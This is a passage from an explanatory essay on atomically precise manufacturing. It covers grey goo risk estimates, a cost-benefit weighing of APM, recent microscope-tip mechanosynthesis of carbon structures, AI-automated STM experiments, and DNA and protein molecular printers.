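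The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a workshop on such safeguards, which led to guidelines in 1999–2000, according to Freitas and Merkle. There is some reason to think voluntary rules can work. Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, points out that privately funded biologists in the United States have followed the government's guidelines on recombinant DNA without being required to. Wen is more doubtful that patents could restrict access, because detecting infringement would require expensive microscopes.

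None of these measures would constrain a government that built its own factories. They could make it much harder for a small group to get an unrestricted factory if every manufacturer used them, but one careless manufacturer could be enough to cause a disaster. A small group could endanger humanity as a whole only if its weapon kept spreading after release, or if many groups acted at about the same time.

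### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", he wrote. Drexler and Phoenix now think this scenario, known as grey goo, is less likely than the other dangers, and they expect those to come first.

Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which Freitas quotes, that factories have no use for free-living machines. A nanofactory does not have to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. It can make the parts of another nanofactory even though none of its machinery could survive outside. They concluded that people could build free-living replicators only "with great difficulty and little incentive". They thought governments should ban them anyway, but considered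 weapons a greater concern because they are easier to build and more likely to attract money. Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident and that somebody would have to design it.

Grey goo would be difficult to design. Freitas reproduces a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five abilities that each machine would need. It would have to travel, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and a computer to read them, turn whatever it found into feedstock, and build copies of itself. The fabricators inside a nanofactory could do only the last of these, and would stop working if someone unplugged them. Grey goo would therefore require more advanced technology than consequential APM.

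Freitas's paper from 2000 asks what would happen if someone built it all the same. The smallest machine he thinks plausible has about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. He then works through what would slow it down:

- **Food.** Ordinary rock contains too little energy to run such machines. Living things contain both energy and carbon, so the goo would have to feed mainly on them.
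- **Scarce elements.** Drexler's designs contain more sulphur than living things or rock can readily supply. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a way to use less.
- **Distance.** Machines that drifted on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. Freitas does not regard this as a firm limit.
- **Heat.** Converting about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules.

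Freitas considers heat the most restrictive limit. If the goo released that energy over 20 months, it would give off about 10¹⁶ watts, a thousand times the power humanity was then generating. This would warm the Earth by about 4°C, which Freitas took to be close to the level that climate monitoring would immediately detect. If the goo finished in four months, the surface would warm by nearly 20°C, and if it finished in twelve days, water would boil. Very slow goo would give off less heat, but Freitas calculates that plants could regrow as fast as it ate them. He puts the threshold for this somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter consumed per year.

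Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would catch every version he examined early enough for defenders to act. The software developer Hal Finney, in a message that Lorrey (2000) quotes, thought the 20-month version made no sense because people would be bound to notice it eventually. He found a faster version more plausible. Freitas argues that faster versions would be detected sooner because of the heat they produce.

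But detecting the goo would not be enough to stop it. Freitas assumes that defenders would already have machines as sophisticated as the goo. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up this research, replied that such a defence sounded too dangerous to deploy. The timings also depend on the goo being inefficient. If it needed only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's theoretical minimum, it could finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming.

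Ordinary bacteria, which have evolved for billions of years, might also outcompete molecular machines. Jones told GiveWell (2014) that APM was unlikely to outperform organisms at the tasks they already perform.

Phoenix nevertheless thinks someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually. Freitas recommended an international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, and long-term research on defences. He opposes a ban on all molecular manufacturing because he expects some people would ignore it while responsible researchers stopped working on defences.

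A small outbreak of grey goo would be an expensive local disaster, but one that nobody could stop would cause extinction. This makes grey goo the most direct path from APM to an existential catastrophe. However, it adds little to the independent risk because it needs technology well beyond the first dangerous factories, so AGI would have more time to arrive first.

### Whether APM could make the world safer

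APM might also reduce some existing dangers. Umbrello and Baum's main example is nuclear war. Precise conventional weapons can do some of the jobs of nuclear weapons, but they are expensive. If APM made them cheap, Russia and the United States might be more willing to give up nuclear weapons, and other countries might follow. A war without nuclear weapons could still be terrible, but it would not fill the upper atmosphere with smoke and cause worldwide famine.

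States might be quicker to use cheap precision weapons, as Umbrello and Baum acknowledge. Gubrud's analysis suggests a larger problem, which is that a country behind in nanotechnology would have good reason to keep its nuclear weapons or build more, since they might be its only way to deter the leader. He also expects that APM could make nuclear weapons easier to produce. Cheap precision weapons would therefore be more likely to lead to disarmament if the main powers got them at about the same time.

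Umbrello and Baum tried to weigh all this together with APM's other effects. They write the total value of APM as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for material wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and anything overlooked. The terms are not given numbers, but each is judged on whether it is likely to be good or bad.

| Sector | Judgement | Main reason |
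|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit | Extra goods matter less to people who are already rich |
| Environment | Very large benefit | Cheap solar power, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Benefit, tentatively | Nuclear disarmament may outweigh the danger from terrorists and rogue states |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | It could catch terrorists or help oppressive governments |
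| AI | Harm, possibly large | Faster computers could make AI more dangerous |
| Space travel | Large benefit | Lighter and cheaper equipment, though the need is not urgent |

Umbrello and Baum exclude grey goo from their comparison of APM's benefits and harms because they consider it too unlikely to matter. They also set aside wealth as a smaller factor, space as not urgent and surveillance as unclear. Two large benefits remain, environmental protection and nuclear disarmament, along with two large harms, violence by rogue actors and more dangerous AI. These might roughly cancel out, but Umbrello and Baum lean towards a net benefit because climate change is a well-established danger that APM might nearly eliminate, while the other dangers are more speculative and depend more on politics or software than on APM.

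They do not claim to have settled the question. Nobody had measured the four large risks well enough to compare them, and the answer would change if rogue actors or AI turned out to be more dangerous than they assumed. The sum also leaves out how the sectors affect each other, and much depends on how governments use the technology.

Some of their premises from 2018 are out of date. They wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. It has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity without help from APM, so APM would probably bring a smaller environmental benefit than they assumed. Disarmament also looks less likely now that the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles has collapsed, in 2019.

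The sum also puts ordinary benefits and existential risks on the same scale. Umbrello and Baum object that the argument for developing AI first assumes APM would do more harm than good without AI to guide it. But Bostrom's argument is about survival, and APM could make most people richer and still increase the chance of extinction. Their objection answers his argument only if APM would reduce total existential risk, for example by removing more danger of nuclear war than it added through new weapons and arms races. They give reasons to think this is possible but don't estimate how likely it is.

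## Building with microscope tips

The second condition is that people build APM before AGI and without AGI's help. How likely that is depends partly on how far laboratories have come. Engineers have proposed two routes to a first molecular factory. The biomolecular route starts from proteins and DNA, and the probe route starts from the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got as far on the probe route as placing carbon atoms on silicon, two at a time, by mechanical motion alone.

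### From xenon to silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a conducting surface and applies a small voltage between them. Some electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, producing a current that falls roughly tenfold when the gap widens by 0.1 nanometres. As the tip scans the surface, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. A map of the tip's height then shows single atoms as bumps.

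In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used an STM to arrange atoms as well as look at them. They lowered the tip over a xenon atom on a nickel surface until the attraction was strong enough to drag the atom, moved the atom to a new place and raised the tip again. They spelled out the company's name with 35 atoms and published the result in 1990. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the letters stayed in place only because the nickel was close to absolute zero.

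Useful solid objects need stronger bonds. In the early 1990s researchers learned to break strong bonds one at a time with a method called hydrogen depassivation lithography. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews its history. The method starts with a silicon crystal whose surface is unreactive because each surface atom carries a hydrogen atom. Electrons from the microscope tip knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. Each removal leaves a silicon atom with an unused bond, called a dangling bond, which reacts with almost anything that reaches it. If researchers then let in phosphine, a gas that contains phosphorus, it reacts only at the bare spots. Researchers first placed single phosphorus atoms this way in 2003, and have since built a transistor whose working part is a single atom.

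Preparing the site with a microscope tip remains the only way to put impurity atoms into silicon to within one atomic spacing. But the tip doesn't place the atoms themselves, which come from a gas whose molecules land at random angles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that atomically precise placement has worked for only a few elements and molecules, including phosphorus and arsenic.

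Chemists have also used tips to join molecules on a metal surface. A pulse of current breaks a weak bond in each molecule, and the tip slides the reactive fragments together. The products are mostly flat, whereas a factory would have to build upwards. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan came closer to what Drexler had in mind. With an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of current, they removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put silicon atoms back by pressing alone.

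### Turning the microscope round

In all these experiments, nobody can see the end of the tip. Operators reshape a tip by pulsing the voltage or pushing it into the surface, and both leave an unknown arrangement of atoms at the point. The arrangement matters little for taking pictures, as long as one atom sticks out further than the rest. But in mechanosynthesis the tip is one of the two reacting chemicals, so an operator who does not know its structure cannot expect the reaction to repeat.

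Barrera and colleagues, all at CBN, got round this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their team includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who described Drexler's factory in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. The heat cleans and blunts the peak, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide with its atoms in the regular rows of a silicon crystal. They scatter tall, stiff molecules on the opposite surface. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, the current flows through the molecule's top, so the molecule acts as a sharp tip and the picture shows the flat end of the pyramid.

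CBN's chemists designed the molecule for this purpose. It has a rigid cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom, three legs that bond to the silicon underneath, and a head made of two carbon atoms and an iodine atom. The iodine is a cap that keeps the carbon from reacting until the operator removes it.

The flat terrace is the building site, and each molecule is a tool that carries its own material. After each reaction, the operator moves the terrace over a fresh molecule. The operator can use that molecule to image the result and then carry out the next reaction in the same place. Each tool delivers only one load, so a million-step job would use up a million molecules. But the building site moves with the pyramid, so the operator can take it to an area with unused tools. If the terrace gets dirty before building starts, the team can reheat it, and has done so at least a dozen times with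 similar results.

The first reaction they tried removed a hydrogen atom from the silicon. They took off a tool's iodine cap, lined up the bare carbon with one hydrogen atom on the terrace, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together. According to their calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen on the silicon while the gap is wide. At 4.4 K, a few degrees above absolute zero, there is far too little heat to overcome it. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower. The reaction worked in 27 of 28 trials.

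The reaction did not need Smalley's extra fingers, because ordinary chemical bonds held the neighbouring atoms in place. The company has also worked on tools that carry other loads. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a note by one of CBN's researchers, describes molecules that present a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest building block for carbon structures.

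### Two carbon atoms at a time

In May 2026 the company reported using its two-carbon tool to add material. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, started with a hydrogen-coated terrace at 4 K and placed each pair of carbon atoms as follows:

1. They applied voltage pulses through the tool to remove two hydrogen atoms from the terrace, one on each side of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms. This left two dangling bonds facing each other.
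2. They moved the building site out of the way and raised the voltage until the iodine cap came off the tool. The tool now ended in a bare, highly reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They lined up the carbon pair with the middle of the trough, set the voltage to zero and switched off the feedback circuit.
4. They brought the two sides together by a set distance, pulled them apart and took a picture. If nothing had changed they tried again, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper each time. That is less than half the length of a carbon pair.
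5. When the picture changed, they moved a fresh tool over the site to see what was there.

The third step is hard because a tool without its iodine cap gives a blurrier picture, which shows the rows of silicon atoms but not the individual atoms along them. In the hydrogen experiment, Barrera and colleagues drew a grid on a sharper picture taken before they removed the cap, then used the visible rows to realign it. They also had to correct for the microscope's slow drift.

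Simulations suggest that the carbon pair moves from the tool to the silicon in three steps. As the tool approaches, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two reactive silicon atoms. As the tool withdraws, the bond between the inner carbon atom and the germanium breaks, leaving the carbon pair standing upright on the silicon. The pair then falls across the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom.

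If Smalley's sticky fingers problem occurred, it would be during the withdrawal, because the carbon stays on the silicon only if its bond to the tool breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon's bond to the tool and 5.14 for its bond to the silicon. By those figures the carbon could easily have stayed on the tool, and only an experiment could settle which bond would break. In practice, the carbon nearly always ended up on the silicon.

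An STM does not directly identify elements, so the team had to infer what they had made. The image matches a simulation of a carbon pair lying across the trough and does not match known defects in silicon. The used tool's images also change as expected if it had lost its carbon. Together, these observations are strong but indirect evidence.

The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K. The team repeated the procedure to arrange nine pairs in an X. The pairs are bonded to the silicon but not to each other, so the X is still a pattern on a surface rather than an object.

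The team then built on the carbon pairs they had already placed. They brought a bare tool up to an existing pair, and the new pair bonded to the old one. When the tool withdrew, it left a four-carbon chain bridging the trough, a structure nobody had reported before. Four consecutive placements produced two such chains side by side.

| Starting point | Intended result | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
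| Two dangling bonds | One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| One pair beside two dangling bonds | Two pairs | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Two pairs | One four-carbon chain and one pair | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| One chain and one pair | Two four-carbon chains | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These yields count only attempts that began from the right starting point, so they leave out any failures in preparing the site. Nine of the 24 failures occurred because the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface. The tool may have bent sideways, or the team may have aimed it slightly wrong.

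The last placement had the lowest yield. With only 32 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 93%, so the drop may be chance. But crowding could also explain it. The same wrong product appeared repeatedly at this stage, and Cowie and colleagues suggest that either the tool or the new chain sometimes bonded to the finished chain beside the target. Inside a block of diamond, every carbon atom has other carbon atoms right next to it, so crowding could be a much bigger problem for a factory than it was here.

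### What the surface and the tool contribute

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much the hydrogen coating helped. It reports tests of the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the other attempts, it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

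The difference in control is larger than the two success rates suggest, because the 54% counts all three arrangements in which the carbon pair could settle on bare silicon, while the 93% counts only the one the team wanted. Blue and colleagues could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. Even if any arrangement were acceptable, five placements in a row at 54% would all succeed only about one time in twenty.

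The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. When the new tool withdrew, the carbon pair came away with a silicon atom attached. This worked in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used the tool to cut an L-shaped hole about ten atoms in size.

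A perfect record over 163 attempts is impressive, but a tool that failed 1.8% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of matching it. The result at 77 K may matter more, because it shows that at least one of these reactions works without extreme cold. By the wobble formula, heat shakes a part about half as far at 77 K as at room temperature. That reaction removes atoms, though, and the carbon placements described in May took place at 4 K.

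Going by CBN's evidence, Smalley's list of reliable reactions now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, adding carbon to silicon, adding carbon to carbon and removing silicon from silicon. The list is still short, but the first of these reactions dates only from 2025. All the results come from one company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and treats the data behind the June paper as its intellectual property.

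### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and nobody can repair a mistake, the chance that *n* steps in a row all succeed is *p*ⁿ. When the probability differs from step to step, the probabilities multiply. For the two four-carbon chains, the chance that all four placements succeed is:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About three in ten attempts to build those eight carbon atoms would therefore go wrong somewhere. Longer jobs quickly become hopeless at this level of reliability:

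| Steps | Chance that all succeed at 93% each | Error rate that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3 × 10³¹ | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million | Effectively zero | 1 in 1.4 million |

At two carbon atoms per step, a million steps would produce only about a tenth of the minimal machine that Drexler sketched, which has some 20 million atoms. An even chance of building the whole machine without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 14 million steps.

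Steps can be much less reliable if the operator can find mistakes and undo them. If each step worked 93% of the time, a thousand steps would take about 1,075 attempts on average. Only failures that the operator missed or could not undo would remain in the product. To have an even chance of finishing a thousand steps flawlessly, the operator could leave no more than about one failure in 100 uncorrected. For a million steps, the limit would be about one in 100,000.

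Operators can already correct hydrogen patterns on silicon. In the roadmap by Schofield and colleagues, John Randall of Zyvex Labs describes a pattern with one hydrogen atom missing and another that should have been removed. The operators spotted both errors in an image, replaced the missing atom and removed the extra one, which left a perfect pattern.

Blue and colleagues did something similar with silicon. Their redesigned tool sometimes knocked a second silicon atom loose and left it on the surface, but they could remove that atom with another tool. They call this "a preliminary form of error correction". Correcting a misplaced carbon pair looks harder, because the operator would have to break its strong bonds to the surface without pulling out silicon or damaging the carbon next to it.

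### One move a minute

Taking a picture after every attempt makes correction possible but slows building. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, run mostly by AI, that gives an idea of how slow. A computer dragged carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface at about 10 K. One program found the molecules in each picture, another assigned each molecule a destination, and a third learned by trial and error what voltage, current and speed to use. The third program received 100 points when a molecule arrived within a set distance of its target, and at most 10 when the molecule only got closer. In one test, that distance was 0.3 nanometres, roughly one atomic spacing in the copper.

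The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes electrons on the copper surface behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Measurements of the electrons confirmed this behavior. The US Department of Energy announced the result in September 2026, in a text AZoNano published as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). The pattern took about 900 moves of roughly a minute each over 25 hours, or about 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule.

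The department's announcement says that the AI worked for more than 25 hours without a human operator, but later acknowledges that somebody had to step in when the tip became unstable. Narasimha and colleagues describe the same problem. At times the molecules kept moving the wrong way, probably because the end of the tip had changed, and a person had to recondition it before the program could continue.

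AI systems have since begun to do that job too. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, connected language models to an STM at Boston College and taught them to recondition a tip. The models then restored a bad tip without further help in two runs, which took 71 and 116 minutes. During the second run, one voltage pulse left several points sticking out of the end of the tip, and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

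The models did less well when something unexpected was wrong. When the researchers secretly installed a bent tip, the model never identified the problem, although a human expert could not get good images from that tip either. In another run, the model stopped after 222 minutes because every area it could reach was dirty. A person then turned the sample by hand to expose a new area, and the model finished in 29 minutes.

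The Oak Ridge system moves molecules, which is much easier than bonding them together. Its carbon monoxide molecules slide over the copper without bonding to each other, so the pattern is closer to IBM's xenon letters than to CBN's carbon chains. AI has also started to control reactions. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites an experiment from earlier that year that used deep learning to drive reactions at individual chosen bonds in molecules on gold.

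Drexler's devices would perform a million operations per second, 60 million times the rate of a microscope that makes one move a minute. If that microscope placed a pair of carbon atoms with every move and never made a mistake, it would take 19 years to place the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal machine.

Removing hydrogen is much faster. In the roadmap's section on scaling up, James Owen, Emma Fowler and Reza Moheimani write that a single tip can remove about 100 atoms per second with atomic precision, or about 1,000 per second without it. At the slower speed, clearing one square micrometre of silicon would take about 19 hours. Randall estimates that patterning the same area would take more than 200 hours, based on an empirical rule that writing tools get slower as their resolution improves.

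### What working in parallel would take

An obvious remedy is to use many tips at once. Owen, Fowler and Moheimani think this first requires a tip that lasts, because atoms on a metal tip can move even at room temperature. Researchers have tried stiffening tungsten tips with nitrogen and making tips from gallium nitride, a hard semiconductor.

The tips also need smaller, faster machinery to move them. In an ordinary STM, the tip and the ceramic tube that moves it are so heavy that they can respond only about 1,000 times per second. Actuators etched from silicon, like the tiny moving parts in a phone's motion sensor, could be about ten times faster and would fit much closer together. Single tips on such actuators have already produced images as sharp as an ordinary STM's. Researchers now weld metal tips onto the actuators with an ion beam, which would not suit mass production, but etching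 the tip from the same silicon as the actuator might.

Each added tip makes control harder because it needs its own feedback circuit and control signals, and its actuator runs on about 100 volts. Faster tips are also more likely to crash into the surface, which is less than a nanometre away, so their circuits would have to anticipate changes instead of just reacting to them. The most compact design would move all the tips sideways together and control only their heights separately. But atomic precision may require each tip to move independently in all three directions, which would take up much more room.

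Software would have to recognise the right place to start and check each pattern afterwards, because nobody could inspect the work of thousands of tips by eye. Owen, Fowler and Moheimani propose starting with a block of perhaps four or nine tips and then making many copies of it.

Their plan is for removing hydrogen, and Randall lists what else mechanosynthesis would need. The machinery would have to position its load to within about 0.1 nanometres in at least three directions, pick up each new part and release it in the right place. Supplying power and control to so many devices would also be a significant problem.

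Even a very large array would fall far short of consequential APM. A factory would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ tips, each placing 100 atoms per second, to build a kilogram of carbon in three days. Randall instead expects today's instruments to lead to assemblers with micrometre-sized moving parts, then to nanometre-sized ones, and eventually to vast numbers of nanoscale machines made by mechanosynthesis. Someone would first have to use mechanosynthesis to build a working moving part, and the longest carbon chain that Cowie and colleagues set out to build has four atoms.

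## Building with proteins and DNA

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016), Drexler said he knew of no promising way to reach APM with microscope tips. The reactions had been unreliable, nobody could undo a mistake, and each tip needed control machinery vastly bigger than itself, which limited how many could work side by side. CBN's results have since weakened the objection about reliability, but not the one about size. The biomolecular route avoids the size problem because the machines themselves are molecules of protein or DNA that assemble in water, and a few milligrams of parts could form about a trillion of them.

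### From a wet printer to a dry factory

The first machine in Drexler's plan is a 3D printer for molecules. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) describes how it might work. Tiny motors, controlled by light signals from outside, would move a print head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective chemical group from one spot on the product, leaving that spot reactive. Building blocks drifting in the water would bump into the product everywhere, but could bond only at the exposed spot. The head would then move to the next spot.

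In another version, the head would hold a block against the chosen spot until the two reacted. Either way, each block would be about a nanometre across and contain a few hundred atoms, so the head would only need to be accurate to about a nanometre.

In self-assembly, the design of each part determines where it goes, so a new product usually needs new parts. A printer gets its instructions from outside, so it can use the same few blocks anywhere in any product.

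The early printers would make parts for better printers, and so on until engineers could build a dry factory like the one in *Nanosystems*. Along the way, the machines would have to take over the work of water, which carries blocks to the product without conveyors and jostles them into every orientation until one fits.

| Stage | Surroundings | What it handles | Accuracy needed | How parts get into place |
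|---|---|---|---|---|
| First printer | Water | Blocks of a few hundred atoms | About 1 nanometre | The machine picks the spot, and random motion does most of the rest |
| Intermediate machines | Water, then less of it | Stiffer and smaller parts | Somewhere in between | The machine controls position, and random motion turns the part the right way round |
| Dry factory | No liquid | Small molecules | About 0.1 nanometres | The machine does everything |

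Drexler thinks the main difficulty shifts from design to manufacture along this path. Soft machines are hard to design but fairly easy to make, since chemists can already produce the molecules and let them assemble themselves. Stiff machines would be easier to design, but nobody can make them yet.

### Parts that fold themselves

DNA is easy to design with because its four chemical letters pair in a fixed way. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a long strand from a virus folds into a chosen shape when short "staple" strands stick to different parts of it and pull them together. According to *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology*, a typical long strand has about 7,249 letters and needs more than 200 staples.

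Folded pieces can then join into bigger structures. A Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *DNA“积木”搭出复杂三维纳米结构，可在溶液中按照预设规则自行组装*, describes DNA cubes from Arizona State University that assemble in solution according to preset rules. The largest structure has about 400 building blocks, is more than 500 nanometres across and weighs about two billion daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). It therefore contains around 200 million atoms, ten times as many as Drexler's minimal machine. Boettner (2026), *Building big with DNA gets a software upgrade*, describes software for designing micrometre-scale DNA structures.

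Self-assembly has thus produced far larger structures than the probe route, but the cubes assemble themselves instead of being placed. The team calculates which kinds of cube will come together only in the intended way. It can also swap cubes in a finished structure, and has used this to change the position of the arms, legs and head of a "dancing robot", which is only a model and cannot do any work.

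### A printer with 56 positions

*A DNA molecular printer capable of programmable positioning and patterning* (Benson, Carrascosa Marzo and colleagues, 2022) describes a device built at Oxford that is probably the closest thing to Drexler's first machine. It consists of three pieces of DNA origami: a flat canvas, a frame with a rail across it, and a sleeve that slides along the rail. The rail also slides along the frame, so the sleeve can reach any of 56 positions over the canvas, about 10 nanometres apart.

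Heat, not a motor, shakes the sleeve back and forth until added DNA strands lock it in the chosen place. Other strands later pull those off to release it. The sleeve carries a catalyst strand, which helps an "ink" strand replace a blocking strand on the canvas below wherever the sleeve stops, much as Drexler's print head would remove a protective group.

The team used the printer to write one dot, or two dots in opposite corners. In tests at nine positions, only 51% of the sleeves were in the right place. Simulations suggested that even a locked sleeve could move about 5 nanometres along the rail and 2.5 nanometres across it. Some ink also stuck to the canvas in the wrong places. The US Department of Energy's *DNA strand displacement driven molecular additive manufacturing* describes a project to build this kind of printer, which aims to fill more than 80% of the designed sites. A printer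 could hardly reach that target if its head were in the right place only about half the time.

It was also very slow. The team left the sleeve overnight to lock onto the rail, then waited an hour for the rail to lock onto the frame. Releasing them took another hour, and printing a dot took ten minutes. Benson and colleagues think that better chemistry and automatic delivery of the strands could cut each move to a few seconds.

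Slowness matters less here than it does for microscope tips, because the printer weighs so little. The lengths of its DNA strands imply a mass of about 11 million daltons. A block of a few hundred atoms would weigh about 2,000 daltons, so the printer would have to place around 5,700 blocks to make its own weight in product. At one block a day, this would take 16 years. To finish in three days, as consequential APM requires, the printer would have to place one block every 45 seconds.

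Cost would be a bigger problem. Each move uses up at least four DNA strands to lock the head and four more to release it, and each strand probably weighs more than the block the head would place. Making a kilogram of product would therefore take many kilograms of custom DNA. Drexler's version would avoid this by using light signals.

Having a trillion printers also makes errors less damaging, up to a point. If each move succeeded 51% of the time, independently of the others, about one printer in 840 would get ten moves in a row right. A trillion printers would still make more than a billion correct copies, though somebody would have to separate them from the faulty ones. After a hundred moves, there would almost certainly be no correct copies.

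### Faster arms and walking proteins

An electric field can move DNA machinery much faster than adding DNA strands can. *Pushing the Frontiers*, a review of AI-guided assembly, describes an arm that Kopperger and colleagues built in 2018 on a platform 55 nanometres square. The arm responds to the field within milliseconds and pulls hard enough to separate the two strands of a DNA double helix. In *Magnetic DNA Origami Nanorotors*, Weiß, Rothfischer and colleagues (2026) attached magnetic cubes to bundles of DNA and controlled hundreds of the resulting rotors with magnetic fields.

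Benson and colleagues doubt that fields could position a head as finely as DNA strands do. A strand fits only one place on the rail, so it stops the head at an exact position, whereas a field only pushes the head in some direction. Using a field to move the head and strands to hold it would limit the machine to the speed of the strands.

Other devices move in fixed steps. *DNA Origami Nanosyringe Pierces and Reseals Membranes to Control Molecular Delivery* (Osama, 2026) describes a DNA syringe that uses chemical fuel to advance about 14 nanometres at a time through an artificial cell membrane. A motor called Tumbleweed, from the University of New South Wales, walks along a DNA track using protein parts that cannot move by themselves. According to another Chinese news report, *人工蛋白“步行器”能沿DNA轨道行走* (刘, 2026), outside chemical signals trigger each step, and reversing their order makes the motor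 walk backwards. Each step covers about 16 nanometres and takes around 16 seconds. So far the motor has walked about 100 nanometres, or six steps.

Drexler's printer would need motors with steps of about one nanometre, roughly fifteen times shorter than those of these motors. A designer could in principle combine two motors with slightly different large steps to reach the positions in between. Even then, the machine would have to hold still enough for the smaller steps to matter.

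### Whether anyone has shown positional assembly

In 2022 Snodin wrote that nobody had demonstrated positional assembly with large protein structures, which might be the first step on Drexler's route, but that a demonstration with DNA might come soon. Benson and colleagues had published a paper on their printer a few days earlier. The printer put a catalyst in a chosen place and caused a reaction there, but it only changed spots on a canvas that had assembled itself and did not build anything.

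In *DNA-Nanostructure-Guided Assembly of Proteins into Programmable Shapes*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a piece of DNA origami as an "assembler" to link proteins together. Each protein carried DNA strands, and the team added and removed other strands in a set order to control which proteins joined. They used the same kind of building block to make a pair, two different arrangements of three blocks and three arrangements of four.

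Positional assembly with DNA machinery therefore exists in a simple form. Outside instructions determined the shape of the product, and the same block served in several designs, as Drexler's plan requires. However, the largest products had only four blocks, and paired DNA strands held them together much more weakly than the bonds in a solid such as diamond would. Nobody seems to have done the same with a machine made mainly of protein, so Snodin's statement about proteins still appears to hold.

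### What AI-designed proteins add

Proteins can catalyse far more reactions than DNA can, and their parts can fit together more tightly. They used to be much harder to design because a small change in the chain of amino acids can change how the whole chain folds. AI has made designing them much easier. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chain, and newer programs can start with a desired shape and find a chain that should fold into it.

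Some of the results look like parts a molecular printer could use. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported protein rings that assemble around protein axles, although only random motion turned them. In 2025 the group reported enzymes, designed from scratch with AI, that catalyze a reaction in several steps.

But neither works like a printer. Ribosomes in living cells still make the designed proteins, which then drift until they meet the molecules they bind to. Each new product needs a new design, as in any self-assembling system. To turn such parts into APM, somebody would have to combine a positioning mechanism, a working head, a supply of building blocks and a way to send instructions, and make the machine reliable enough to build something larger than itself.

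Better protein design helps most at the start of Drexler's path, where design is the hard part, and much less at the end, where the hard part is making the machines.

### From soft to stiff

Even in a very well-designed machine made of soft material such as DNA, the parts keep moving. Foresight Institute's *Using DNA nanotechnology to position molecules with atomic precision* describes a DNA hinge that Funke and Dietz used to set the distance between two molecules. They could adjust the average distance by as little as 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, but at room temperature the actual distance varied by about half a nanometre either way. Most DNA origami is less precise. *Structure-based DNA memory with Boolean random access* puts the variation in the position of attached parts at about 5 nanometres.

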